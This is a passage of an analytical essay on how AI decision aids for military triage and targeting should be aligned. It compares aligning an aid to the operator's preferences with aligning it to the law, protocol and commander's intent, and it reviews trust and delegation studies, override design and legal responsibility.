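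The ban on adverse distinction by nationality still applies when patients are equally urgent, so an aid can't break ties by favoring friends over enemies, as a supporter of the operator's standard might propose. The text is less clear about patients from two companies of the same army, since a soldier's unit isn't on the list of forbidden criteria. But the ICRC rejects any distinction on non-medical grounds, so an aid would be safer using order of arrival or a random draw.

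In the case of the single evacuation seat, the law puts B, the captured enemy with the treatable chest wound, ahead of A, the comrade whose leg has stopped bleeding. Article 12 refers to treatment, not transport, but the seat here determines who reaches a surgeon in time, so the same rule should apply. The law doesn't settle whether B should go ahead of C, the ally with the head wound. The medic could send C as the sickest or B as the most likely to benefit, since both are medical reasons, but may not choose C for being an ally. A triage protocol has to set which medical reason takes priority.

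### Who gets into the hospital

Some armed forces also limit who reaches triage through medical rules of eligibility, which set out which patients a military hospital will admit. These rules may be different for the force's own troops than for local soldiers and civilians. In *How Should Access to Military Health Care Facilities Be Controlled in Conflict?*, Bricknell, Whetham and colleagues (2022) describe a balance between duties under the Geneva Conventions, medical support for the mission, and coordination with other health care providers.

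The practical defence is that a hospital with ten beds can't fill them all with local patients and still be ready when one of its own convoys hits a mine. Defenders can also argue that a force may legally owe less to someone at the gate whom a working local hospital could treat, because the duty of care falls on the party that has the wounded person in its power. That argument doesn't justify excluding B, who is a captive and therefore in the force's power.

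Critics object to rules that turn patients away for reasons unrelated to their condition. *Whose Side Are You On?* lists applying eligibility rules according to "factors other than clinical need" among the ways doctors have breached their responsibilities. NATO's *AMedP 8.19*, a publication on the ethics of military health care, covers both eligibility rules and dual loyalty, the conflict between a clinician's duties to the patient and to the force.

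Even if an aid ranks everyone inside the hospital strictly by medical need, these rules may already have sorted people by nationality at the gate. A tester who examined only the ranking would miss that earlier sorting.

### Treating first those who can fight again

Mission and medicine conflict most sharply over returning soldiers to duty, which has always been one of army medicine's aims. Beam's *Medical Ethics on the Battlefield*, a chapter of a US Army textbook, discusses returning lightly wounded soldiers to duty and the obligation to "Preserve the Fighting Strength". Treating a lightly wounded soldier quickly is lawful if nobody sicker has to wait. Putting that soldier first when resources are scarce, a practice known as reverse triage, is disputed.

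Wiggins (2026), in a paper from a US Army staff college ethics symposium, describes recent arguments for not always treating the sickest first in large-scale combat, on the grounds that a force short of soldiers may lose and that winning quickly is the best way to save the most people. In *Caring for Compatriots*, the ethicist Michael Gross argues that military necessity can conflict with medical necessity in war and sometimes override it. On that view, a medic who insists on treating the sickest first may cause more deaths than they prevent.

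*Whose Side Are You On?* takes the opposite view. Its list of doctors' historical breaches includes favouring soldiers who were more likely to return to battle over those most likely to die without care. The text of Article 12 supports the critics, since military usefulness isn't a medical reason. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Medical duties* adds that nobody may require medical personnel to give priority to any person or group. A commander who couldn't lawfully order a medic to treat A first shouldn't be able to get the same result by changing a setting in the medic's decision aid.

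The defenders' argument also requires an aid to weigh the life of the patient who waits against the number of lives one returned soldier saves, which nobody knows. That number might be large in a desperate defence, but in most battles one more soldier makes no measurable difference, while the harm to the patient is immediate.

### Are the rules enough?

One objection to using rules as an alignment target is that they permit many foolish decisions. The captain could lawfully abandon the bridge before the tanks arrive. In the study by Bagci and colleagues, 2,304 of the 8,640 plans amount to cancelling the strike. Cancelling never breaks a limit and earns a score of about 0.34, mostly because the aircraft survive. A planner that always cancelled would have a perfect compliance record but would never hit a target. The researchers point out that one can't tell from the record alone whether a planner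 failed to find an acceptable plan or had none to find.

Supporters can reply that the law sometimes forbids inaction too. Article 3 of the *1949 Geneva Convention I*, which covers civil wars, requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded and sick, so a medic who could safely help would break this rule by driving past. Supporters can also accept the rest of the objection, because rules can limit an aid's options while another standard, such as the commander's intent or the operator's preferences, ranks the options that remain.

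That concession makes the accuracy of the limits more important, because an operator may never see an option that the aid has removed. If the captain's aid still counts refugees on the bridge after the last one has crossed, it will continue to leave out the option of destroying the bridge. The aid should therefore list the options it has removed, with the rule and the fact behind each, so that a captain who can see that the bridge is empty can correct the error.

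## Letting doctrine set the limits and the operator choose within them

A layered design applies the standards in order. The law and the rules of engagement limit what the aid may recommend, the protocol and the commander's intent narrow those options, and the aid uses the operator's attributes only to choose among the options that remain.

The case for this design is that it applies each standard only where the argument for that standard is good. DARPA's argument for copying a person concerns decisions with no right answer, so it does not justify a medic ignoring the Geneva Conventions. The argument for doctrine is strongest on questions the force has already settled and weakest on those its manuals leave open.

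### The selection rule

The aid starts with the actions that the law and the rules of engagement permit. It keeps those that rank highest under the protocol, and of those, the ones that best serve the commander's intent. If F is the set that remains, the aid recommends the member of F nearest the operator's profile:

choice = argmin over a in F of √ Σ (sₖ(a) − tₖ)²

"Argmin" means the option that gives the smallest value. As in Adams and colleagues' formula, sₖ(a) is option a's score on attribute k and tₖ is the operator's target. Because the final choice comes from a formula, a builder can shorten the list of options without retraining the model.

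The steps run in strict order, so the operator's preferences can't restore an option that the law has ruled out. They could do so in an aid that balances rules against preferences.

When there is a single evacuation seat, the law rules out sending A, the comrade with the leg wound, ahead of B, the enemy fighter with the chest wound. SALT puts C, the dying ally, in the Expectant category, which leaves only B. For the medic with targets of 0.9 on affiliation focus and 0.4 on saving the most lives, B is the worst match of the three, at a distance of 1.08 compared with 0.14 for A. The aid still recommends B, as it would for any medic.

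### When the profile decides

Suppose D, a soldier from the medic's unit who is bleeding into the abdomen, takes A's place. Without surgery, D will die sooner than B, but with surgery, D is less likely to survive. Both are Immediate under SALT, and the flow chart in Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage* doesn't rank casualties within a category. Urgency and the chance of survival are both medical reasons, so the law allows either choice.

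If B scores 1.0 on saving the most lives and D scores 0.3, a medic with a target of 0.8 gets B, and one with a target of 0.2 gets D.

Besides removing unlawful options, the builder has to delete affiliation focus and merit focus from the profile. If the first medic's profile also includes an affiliation target of 0.9, the distances become 0.92 for B and 0.51 for D, and the aid switches to D. D is a lawful choice, but the aid can't lawfully choose D for being a comrade, because the ICRC accepts only medical reasons for priority. Kitware's step for predicting which attributes are relevant wouldn't make these deletions, because affiliation may be highly relevant to what the medic would do.

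A different choice arises if the medic has stabilised B and suspects that more wounded lie beyond a ridge. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the parties must search for the wounded without delay whenever circumstances permit, and treat them with the least possible delay. One medic can't do both. If the protocol and the intent don't settle the choice either, the aid uses the attribute that McVay and colleagues call "search or stay". It advises a medic who leans towards searching to cross the ridge, and one who leans towards staying to remain with B.

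The commander's intent can remove the choice that doctrine leaves to the medic. If its end state is that every casualty is accounted for before the unit withdraws at dusk, the aid ranks searching first regardless of the medic's preference.

### How far existing systems go

Cohn and colleagues describe an ITM prototype that comes close to this arrangement. The prototype, a language model, retrieved doctrinal triage guidance, then proposed a category for each casualty and explained it. Its developers used prompts and selected cases to make two versions for each attribute, one high and one low. But the model received both doctrine and preferences as text in its prompt, which doesn't prevent it from choosing an option that doctrine rules out. Cohn and colleagues accept that personalisation "must be bounded by doctrinal or ethical baselines". They warn that an aid tuned to someone with a strong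 quality-of-life preference might give severely disabled patients lower priority.

Some developers outside medicine have built a doctrine layer without a personal one. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) presents a tool that answers pilots' questions from tactical manuals. Three Brazilian fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5, depending on the language model. They thought the relevance of the retrieved passages most needed improvement. That weakness would be more serious in a layered aid, because the wrong passage would set the wrong limits.

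The passage also has to be current. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) cites the battlefield first-aid guidelines of January 2024, and the committee that writes them has since changed its triage method. An aid that took its limits from the 2024 edition might enforce the old method.

In ATRACT, a British university project, software assesses casualties and the medic decides what to do. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that films casualties while sensors on their bodies send heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. Software combines the footage and sensor data to rate each injury as low, mild or severe. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed "ethical hard stops" for matters such as the Geneva Conventions, with adaptive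 software working within them. It also recommends that medics be free to adapt the software's advice to the tactical situation, the supplies and the patient.

ATRACT does not need a profile, because the medic is there to choose. This weakens the case for the layered design, since an aid could list the permitted options whenever the operator is present and let them pick. A profile is useful only when the operator has delegated the decision or has too little time to read a list.

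ATRACT is also at an early stage: the drone system had not reached testing when Lee and colleagues wrote, so nobody knows how well the hard stops would work. Ahmad and colleagues tested the software on footage of healthy cadets acting out injuries, with vital signs adjusted to resemble those of intensive-care patients. It recognised 85.7% of the actions. Nearly all the accuracies they report are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests a tiny test set, perhaps seven clips. The project's video model misclassified an arm injury as a collapse. After an error like that, a hard stop that prioritises the worst injured would protect the wrong person.

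### A senior medic or a panel

The preferences in the last layer don't have to be the user's. DARPA speaks of aligning algorithms with "groups or individual humans", and Turek of matching "trusted humans". One practical reason to look beyond the user, according to DARPA, is that novices often face hard battlefield decisions when no leader or technical expert is available. An aid set to a respected senior medic's preferences would give a novice roughly the advice they would have asked for by radio. It would also take less work to build, since only a few senior medics would have to answer the profiling questions.

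With a panel of experts, the builder has to decide how to combine their targets. Suppose three of five experts have a target of 0.9 on saving the most lives and two have a target of 0.1. Three casualties are equally urgent under the protocol and score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on that measure. The panel's average target is 0.58, so the selection rule picks the second casualty, whose score is closest, though none of the five experts would have chosen that casualty. A better method is to run the rule once for each expert and take a vote, which the first casualty wins by three to two. The aid could also show the operator that the panel was split.

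The drawback is that DARPA's hypothesis about delegation no longer supports the design, because a junior medic may decide quite differently from a senior one. Junior medics may trust the senior medic's judgement out of respect, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Experience can also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues note that cheap air defences in Ukraine have made helicopter evacuation increasingly vulnerable, so a surgeon who learned triage when helicopters came quickly may be a poor guide in a war where they come slowly or not at all.

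A force that chose the panel and published its preferences would almost be writing a new protocol, which may be the better solution for gaps that recur often.

### Who draws the line

The obvious objection to layering is that it only moves the dispute to how much of the manual should count as a limit. Supporters of doctrine will want all of it to count, and supporters of the operator will want almost none of it to.

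The line between doctrine's limits and the operator's choices can easily blur, as it does in ITM's own research. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, in *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, list five attributes of people who make triage decisions, and one is willingness to deviate from policy or doctrine, on a scale from 1 to 10. Protocol focus, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, is similar. A layered aid has to leave such attributes out, or apply them only to doctrine that the force regards as optional, because otherwise the operator's profile would help determine whether the limits apply.

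Phillips and colleagues also cite care for enemy combatants as an example of deviating from policy. The law of war requires that care, so a builder who based the limits on their example would remove a legally required option.

The complaint is fair about protocols but much weaker about the law, which neither the builder nor the medic can choose. Even for protocols, layering helps because people with authority can decide in advance, and in writing, which provisions are binding. The U.S. Army's distinction between prescriptive and descriptive doctrine gives them a starting point. If an aid doesn't separate the layers, people may not find out which provisions are binding until a medic and the software disagree over a patient.

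### How much is left

Once all the limits are applied, the operator's profile may have little effect. In a scenario from Phillips and colleagues, a roadside bomb wounds six people, including an intelligence officer whose safe return is the purpose of the mission. The officer has an eye injury and stable vital signs. A medic who puts the mission first might treat the officer early, but a layered aid would not give the officer priority, because others are in more danger. One soldier has a partly severed leg, and another has a chest wound and trouble breathing. SALT would probably classify both as Immediate, and the profile could determine which of them is treated first.

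Two more soldiers are unresponsive with severe burns. They are Immediate or Expectant depending on whether they are likely to survive, which is a matter of judgement. If the aid makes that judgement with the operator's profile in its prompt, the operator's preferences will affect the limits. The builder should have the aid apply the protocol first, without access to the profile.

The opposite problem is more likely in targeting, where a strike planner may begin with thousands of plans and still have hundreds after the rules have removed the rest. Unless the commander's intent ranks those, an officer's appetite for risk could almost entirely determine which plan is chosen. The evidence on operators' profiles comes from triage, so this is a guess about how a layered aid would behave in targeting.

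Builders could measure how much room doctrine leaves the operator by running the aid on a few hundred realistic cases, changing only the operator's profile, and counting how often the recommendation changes. If it changes in 3% of cases, profiling every medic is hardly worth the effort. If it changes in 80%, the force should ask whether its doctrine is setting the limits.

### When the operator needs to depart from protocol

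An aid that treated every line of a protocol as a hard limit would fail medics when they most needed to improvise, because emergencies don't always fit the protocol. According to *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage*, American guidance for emergency services, the objectives and basic strategies are the same in every incident, but tactics vary with the resources and the situation. Lee and colleagues point out that saving one casualty in ten might count as a success under enemy fire, while losing five in ten somewhere safer might count as a failure.

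The aid can respond to a departure from doctrine by refusing it, warning about it, or permitting it with a recorded reason. Refusal means the aid won't recommend the action or carry it out, although a medic can still lift A into the vehicle by hand. Refusal suits clear legal limits. Lee and colleagues add a security argument that an enemy could imitate a commander's or medic's voice and order the system to change its priorities. They want some casualty priority rules to hold whatever instructions arrive. Even under such rules, the operator should be able to correct the facts the aid relies on.

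A warning leaves the operator free to go ahead, but people stop reading warnings that come too often. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where software produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order. Across inpatients and outpatients, doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts.

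The same software asked doctors for a reason each time they overrode an alert, but the answers were of little use. For 37.7% of overrides doctors selected no reason, and for another 43.3% they selected "physician approved override". Most of the typed explanations were strings such as "Gjgfh". Pharmacists who reviewed 307 overrides judged 79% appropriate, but the recorded reasons would rarely have shown which ones. The inappropriate overrides could be dangerous, since only 16 of the 37 overrides of new drug-allergy alerts were appropriate.

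Asking better questions may improve the record of why people override an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. Their most common reasons included "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" and "will discuss with patient", which make clinical sense. That menu listed things a doctor might be about to do, while most of the Saudi options stated only who had approved or reviewed the order. Neither study involved anyone under fire, and a medic in that position will have even less patience with a menu.

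DARPA expects some future systems to let people override the algorithm. But if the medic has delegated the decision, nobody is there to read a warning or give a reason, so the aid should stay within the protocol or return the decision to the medic.

With the medic present, a sensible aid would combine these responses. If the medic wants to send A because A is a comrade, the aid does not recommend it. If C wakes up and obeys commands, the medic enters this and the aid sorts C again. If B can't sit upright and the vehicle has no room for a stretcher, the medic taps "casualty can't travel". The aid then offers the seat to the next casualty and records the reason, which may matter later when someone asks who was responsible.

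## Whether operators trust an aid that decides as they do

Operators can ignore any of these aids, and are unlikely to delegate to one they doubt. Supporters of operator alignment predict that people will trust an aid more if it decides as they do. ITM's researchers have tested this in a series of experiments, all on triage rather than targeting.

### From no effect to a modest one

Cohn and colleagues began with a dry run in which 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics worked through triage scenarios in text and virtual reality. The scenarios measured how much each person favoured saving the most lives or preserving quality of life. Participants then saw the choices of anonymous decision-makers, which were really AIs tuned to various profiles, and rated how much they trusted each one and whether they would delegate to it. Alignment between participant and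 AI did not significantly predict trust on either attribute.

A sample of 32 could easily miss a weak effect, so this doesn't refute the prediction. The researchers also found that they had asked too few questions to draw accurate profiles, and that participants often didn't understand a trade-off well enough to apply their own preferences to it.

The next study added a severity score for each casualty, cut each scenario to six decisions, and showed participants the options the AI rejected as well as those it chose. This time, participants were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI that matched them on saving lives. Matching on quality of life made no reliable difference. The severity scores may explain this, since they helped participants judge who might survive but not how well survivors would recover.

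The researchers then recalculated the alignment scores with their newer method, which is based on a calibration group. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation on both attributes. The participants, their choices and their trust ratings were the same as before.

This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because the researchers developed the method after the old one had failed to produce the expected result for quality of life. Suppose matching on quality of life has no effect on trust, and there are five reasonable ways to score it. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will show an effect is 23%. Methods applied to the same data aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%. Cohn and colleagues could fairly reply that a better measure should reveal real relationships that a crude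 one hides. To find out whether the new result is real or a false positive, someone would have to fix the method in advance and test it on new people.

The latest American study, by McVay and colleagues, measured attributes other than quality of life. The researchers recruited nurses, paramedics, physician assistants and combat medics, but they report results for 64 people, too few to show whether the findings hold for each job. They measured each participant's attributes and chose two targets for the AI, the one closest to the participant and the one furthest away. Participants then rated their trust in an aligned AI, a misaligned one and a baseline. Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once.

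The square of the correlation is about 0.05, which means that alignment accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The correlation might be even lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately compared the best and worst matches available.

When participants had to choose between the aligned aid and the baseline, however, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which matches DARPA's goal for the programme's second phase. This large majority is consistent with the small correlation because a forced choice records only which aid a person prefers, however slight the preference. For example, if three medics rate the baseline at 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and each rates the aligned aid 0.4 higher, all three would choose the aligned aid. But the correlation between alignment and trust would be only about 0.24, because most of the variation among the six ratings comes from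 how trusting each medic is in general.

Medics had to pick one of the two aids even if they trusted neither, so the 85% does not measure the share of decisions they would hand over to an aid.

### Other tests of the prediction

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025, also reports this finding. It uses medical triage as its example of a field where experts disagree.

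*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes an ITM pilot with 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made triage choices, then saw a fictional decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a closely matched case. They trusted the decision-maker more when it agreed with them (odds ratio 1.87). At that ratio, if half of them gave a high trust rating to a decision-maker that disagreed with them, about 65% would give one to a decision-maker that agreed.

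The pilot also varied the explanations. One group saw the decision-maker's reasons, another had to press a button to see them, and a third got none. Trust was lower without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI, but their figures don't support this. The interaction between explanations and agreement was not significant, and the estimates suggest the opposite pattern. Compared with having reasons behind a button, having none cut the odds of a higher rating by 36% when the AI had disagreed and by about 10% when it had agreed. If that pattern is real, explanations would raise trust more in a protocol-aligned aid, which often disagrees with its operator, than in one that copies the operator.

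The British trials of October 2025 used ITM's methods with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers measured four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and the number of lives saved. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't, and participants decided whether they trusted this medic enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026, so the trials are not yet evidence for or against the prediction.

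Cohn and colleagues also hid from participants which decision-makers were AIs. This stops people's feelings about machines from distorting the comparison, but a medic in the field will know that the aid is software. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting research on what difference this knowledge makes. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people prefer humans to make life-and-death decisions. Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, because they thought the AI was less likely to act in its own interests.

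### Asking for advice and handing over the decision

People may want different things from an aid that advises them than from one that decides in their place. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons drawn from those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

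When participants chose which adviser they would ask, 40% of choices went to the one that shared their values but opposed their decision. The adviser that matched them on both got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%. People asking for advice may welcome a challenge from someone who cares about the same things. But Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which option participants favoured, without asking what they would do, so some of those who picked the "opposing" adviser may have agreed with it.

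That preference disappeared when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. Among those willing to let an AI act for them, the three advisers were about equally popular. This doesn't contradict ITM's results, because every adviser matched the participant in some way, and participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks. Participants' willingness to use any AI varied a great deal. They refused every adviser in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message, and 38% of choices about whom to let act. A medic with thirty casualties may be more willing to accept help than someone with an everyday task, but a forced choice between advisers can't show whether the medic would rather refuse them all.

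### Whether the trust is deserved

DARPA wants AI that people are "willing to trust" without being "foolish to do so". Turek presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". But the experiments test only whether people are willing to trust an aid. They don't measure whether casualties do better under an aligned aid, which largely determines whether trusting it is sensible.

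*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a first-order decision, such as which path to take at a fork, from the second-order decision of whose advice to use. A medic who delegates to an aid is making a second-order decision and needs to know whether the aid is good enough for the task. The fact that the aid decides as the medic does is some evidence that it is, but weak evidence if they both make the same mistakes.

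Many triage decisions include a factual question, such as which of two casualties is more likely to survive. Suppose a medic and an aid each answer such questions correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 62.5% of cases and be right in 90% of those, so the medic has good reason to be confident when the aid agrees and to look again when it doesn't. If the aid copies the medic, they always agree but are still right only 75% of the time, so its agreement may make the medic more confident without providing any new information.

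Supporters of aligning aids to the operator can answer that ITM is meant to copy a person's values, not their medical errors. The distinction is fair in principle, but a profile built from choices can pick up both, since a medic who underestimates the survival chances of people with head wounds will make the same choices as one who puts less weight on saving them.

It can be rational to trust someone because they agree with you. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people tended to favour AI verdicts that fit their own beliefs, and notes that this tendency can reflect sound reasoning as well as bias. An experienced surgeon who is usually right has some reason to trust an aid that independently reaches the same conclusions. The argument is weaker for a novice, and it doesn't apply to an aid built to agree with its user.

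*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated an agreeable chatbot as more capable and more moral, although its agreement could harm their judgement. An aligned aid does not flatter the operator, because it chooses without first hearing the operator's opinion. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high trust rating as a sign of good advice.

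### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake when correcting it took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. If alignment makes operators think better of an aid, it could make them less likely to catch its errors, though nobody in ITM has reported testing this.

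The best military evidence is more reassuring. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for young, university-educated members of the public. Those percentages include rounds when the advice was correct. For rounds when it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

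Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, nearly the same rate as the public. That figure is probably too high, so it may not show that soldiers are more likely to ignore a good aid than to obey a bad one. The study counts advice as followed only if the person switched to it. The 516 rounds in the analysis are close to the total number of easy rounds in which these cadets would have received AI advice, so they seem to include many in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

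In the same experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, against 4.6% when they learned it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. A force that wants well-founded trust can therefore hope to build it by testing an aid and telling operators the results, without making the aid resemble them.

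Unlike the cadets, physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) erred towards too much trust. They gave an AI agent their highest reliance ranking in 49 cases in which it was wrong, and withheld that ranking in only 5 in which it was right. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the physicians' results are a reason not to assume that medics will be as sceptical as officers in training.

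### When imperfect alignment is good enough

People often delegate to others whose values differ from their own, such as a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this is rational. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, which is the set of problems and options available to it.

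Their test gives each decision-maker a score:

S = L − G

L is the expected loss from wrong decisions and G is the expected gain from right ones, both judged by the values of the person delegating. A lower score is better, so that person should delegate if the agent's score on the problems it would face is no higher than their own score on the problems they would face.

In an invented example, a medic gets 70 of 100 equally important decisions right. The score is wrong decisions minus right ones, so lower is better, and the medic scores 30 − 70 = −40. An aid with better estimates of survival gets 80 right on the facts, but the medic disagrees with its values in 6 of those. By the medic's standards the aid gets 74 right and 26 wrong, for a score of −48, so the medic should delegate. If the medic disagreed with its values in 12 of the 80, the aid would score −36 and the medic should keep the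 decision.

The medic should delegate after all if the second aid can sort 150 casualties in the time the medic takes to sort 100 and the same proportions hold. Its score is then 48 − 102 = −54. Dstl makes a similar argument for its own research, suggesting that medics who are more confident in delegating could triage and treat larger groups more quickly.

All of this concerns delegation in a particular context. Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to delegate any decision at all requires much more. The person delegating must be prepared to adopt the agent's expectations on learning them, and the agent's values must match the person's almost perfectly. A commander who hands an entire combat hospital to software is closer to that case than a medic who lets it tag casualties, which is a reason to approve an aid one task at a time.

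Whether an aid is aligned depends on who is delegating to it. ITM's experiments use the medic's values as the standard. But the force grants the medic's authority, and if the force is the one delegating, an aid that copies the medic's departures from protocol is misaligned. The same mathematics applies in either case, so it can't be used to determine who is delegating.

No one will know an aid's alignment for certain, either. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses a choice to delegate to an AI that may share the designer's goals or work against them. If the designer can't put bounds on how likely treatment is to succeed in the cases the AI handles, every improvement in the best outcome worsens the worst outcome by the same amount. An aid might work against its operator if an enemy has tampered with it, but a slightly inaccurate profile would not make it adversarial.

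### The cost of an aid nobody uses

The most practical reply to these worries is that an aid can save lives only if medics use it. Responders abandoned formal triage tools in most of the military mass-casualty events that researchers reviewed, so slightly worse advice that medics follow may do more good than better advice that they ignore.

Whether that is true depends on how accurate each aid is and how often medics follow it. Suppose medics alone make the right choice 75% of the time, a protocol-aligned aid 85% and an operator-aligned aid 78%. If medics follow the protocol-aligned aid in half of all cases and the operator-aligned aid in 90%, the protocol-aligned aid improves their accuracy more, by 5 percentage points compared with 2.7. If they followed the protocol-aligned aid in only a fifth of cases, it would add 2 points, less than the operator-aligned aid. No study has measured these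 quantities for the same group of medics.

The calculation also assumes that medics ignore advice at random. They are more likely to ignore it when they disagree, which is when it could change what they do. If a medic has already decided what to do, a perfectly aligned aid would recommend the same thing and leave the casualty's treatment unchanged. It would help by saving time, or by acting when the medic is busy. The reply therefore supports operator alignment much more strongly for delegation than for advice.

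Researchers also know less about whether people use decision aids than about what they think of them. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system, but only 11 documented favourable changes in how clinicians behaved. A medic who rates an aid highly after an experiment may still not use it in the field.

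### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would randomly assign medics to different aids and compare the casualties' outcomes as well as the medics' trust in the aid. It would need at least an operator-aligned aid, a protocol-aligned aid and a layered one. Adding an aid set to a colleague's profile would show whether the personal match matters, and adding a group with no aid would show whether any of the aids helps. Participants would know they were using software and could decline to use it.

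The researchers would also plant errors. In some cases, a faulty sensor would mislead every aid equally, to test whether medics catch mistakes less often when the aid usually agrees with them. In others, the medic's own leanings would lead to an avoidable death. An operator-aligned aid might recommend the choice that causes the death, while a protocol-aligned aid might prevent it.

Researchers could compare survival under each aid without risking real casualties by using a physiology simulator like the one Clipp and colleagues used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 75% to 80%, they would need about 1,100 simulated casualties per aid. If each medic treated 20 casualties, that would take 55 medics per aid, and somewhat more in practice because casualties treated by the same medic tend to have similar outcomes. Smith and colleagues call for tests in military exercises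 and emergency drills, where time pressure might change the results.

Supporters of aligning aids to the operator could object that survival is the wrong measure for decisions with no right answer. The experiment could not show whose values are correct, but it could measure how each aid affects trust and survival. If medics trusted the operator-aligned aid more than the protocol aid and no more casualties died with it, the case for it would be much stronger. If medics trusted it more but more casualties died, a force would have good reason to prefer the protocol and work on persuading medics to use it. A layered aid would be the best choice if medics trusted it nearly as much as the aid aligned to them and casualties survived as often as with the protocol aid.

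Using the same design for targeting would require measuring different outcomes, such as missed targets, civilians harmed and unlawful strikes recommended. Military judges would have to agree beforehand on how to weigh them.

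## Who answers for a decision the aid shaped

If a casualty dies after a medic follows a decision aid, there can be several correct answers to who was responsible, depending on the kind of responsibility. Legal responsibility concerns what a court can punish or order someone to pay for. Command responsibility, in the everyday military sense, means a commander answers to superiors for whatever the unit does. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. For example, a commander can lose their post over an error nobody could have foreseen, while a developer whose careless design causes a death may never face a court.

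### One death under each target

Suppose the medic in the single-seat evacuation case follows the aid and evacuates A, the comrade with the leg wound. B, the enemy prisoner with the chest wound, dies before another vehicle arrives. The aid could have recommended A under any alignment target.

| Alignment target | Why the aid chose A | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The profile favoured the medic's own unit | The medic, and whoever left that attribute in the profile |
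| The protocol | The aid judged B unlikely to survive and tagged B Expectant | The developer if the estimate was poor, the protocol's authors if the rule was |
| Commander's intent | The intent was to keep every fighter in the line | The commander |
| Rules of engagement and the law | Someone had entered B's wound as minor | Whoever entered it, and whoever could have checked |

The officer who approved the aid has something to explain in every row of the table, because testing might have exposed the fault. A layered aid could fail in any of these ways, so an inquiry would first have to find out which layer removed B.

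In American courts, the developer is especially hard to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A developer can easily write a published protocol into a specification, but would find it harder to show that the government had approved a profile inferred from one medic's answers. Aligning the aid to the operator might therefore leave the developer more exposed to liability.

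Makers of targeting aids may have even more protection. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over the shootdown, including claims against companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system.

### The operator's own decision

Supporters of operator alignment can argue that it leaves responsibility with the operator. The medic would have sent A without the aid, and can explain the choice because the aid applied the medic's own reasons. This is a good argument when the operator is an experienced commander who has studied and accepted the profile.

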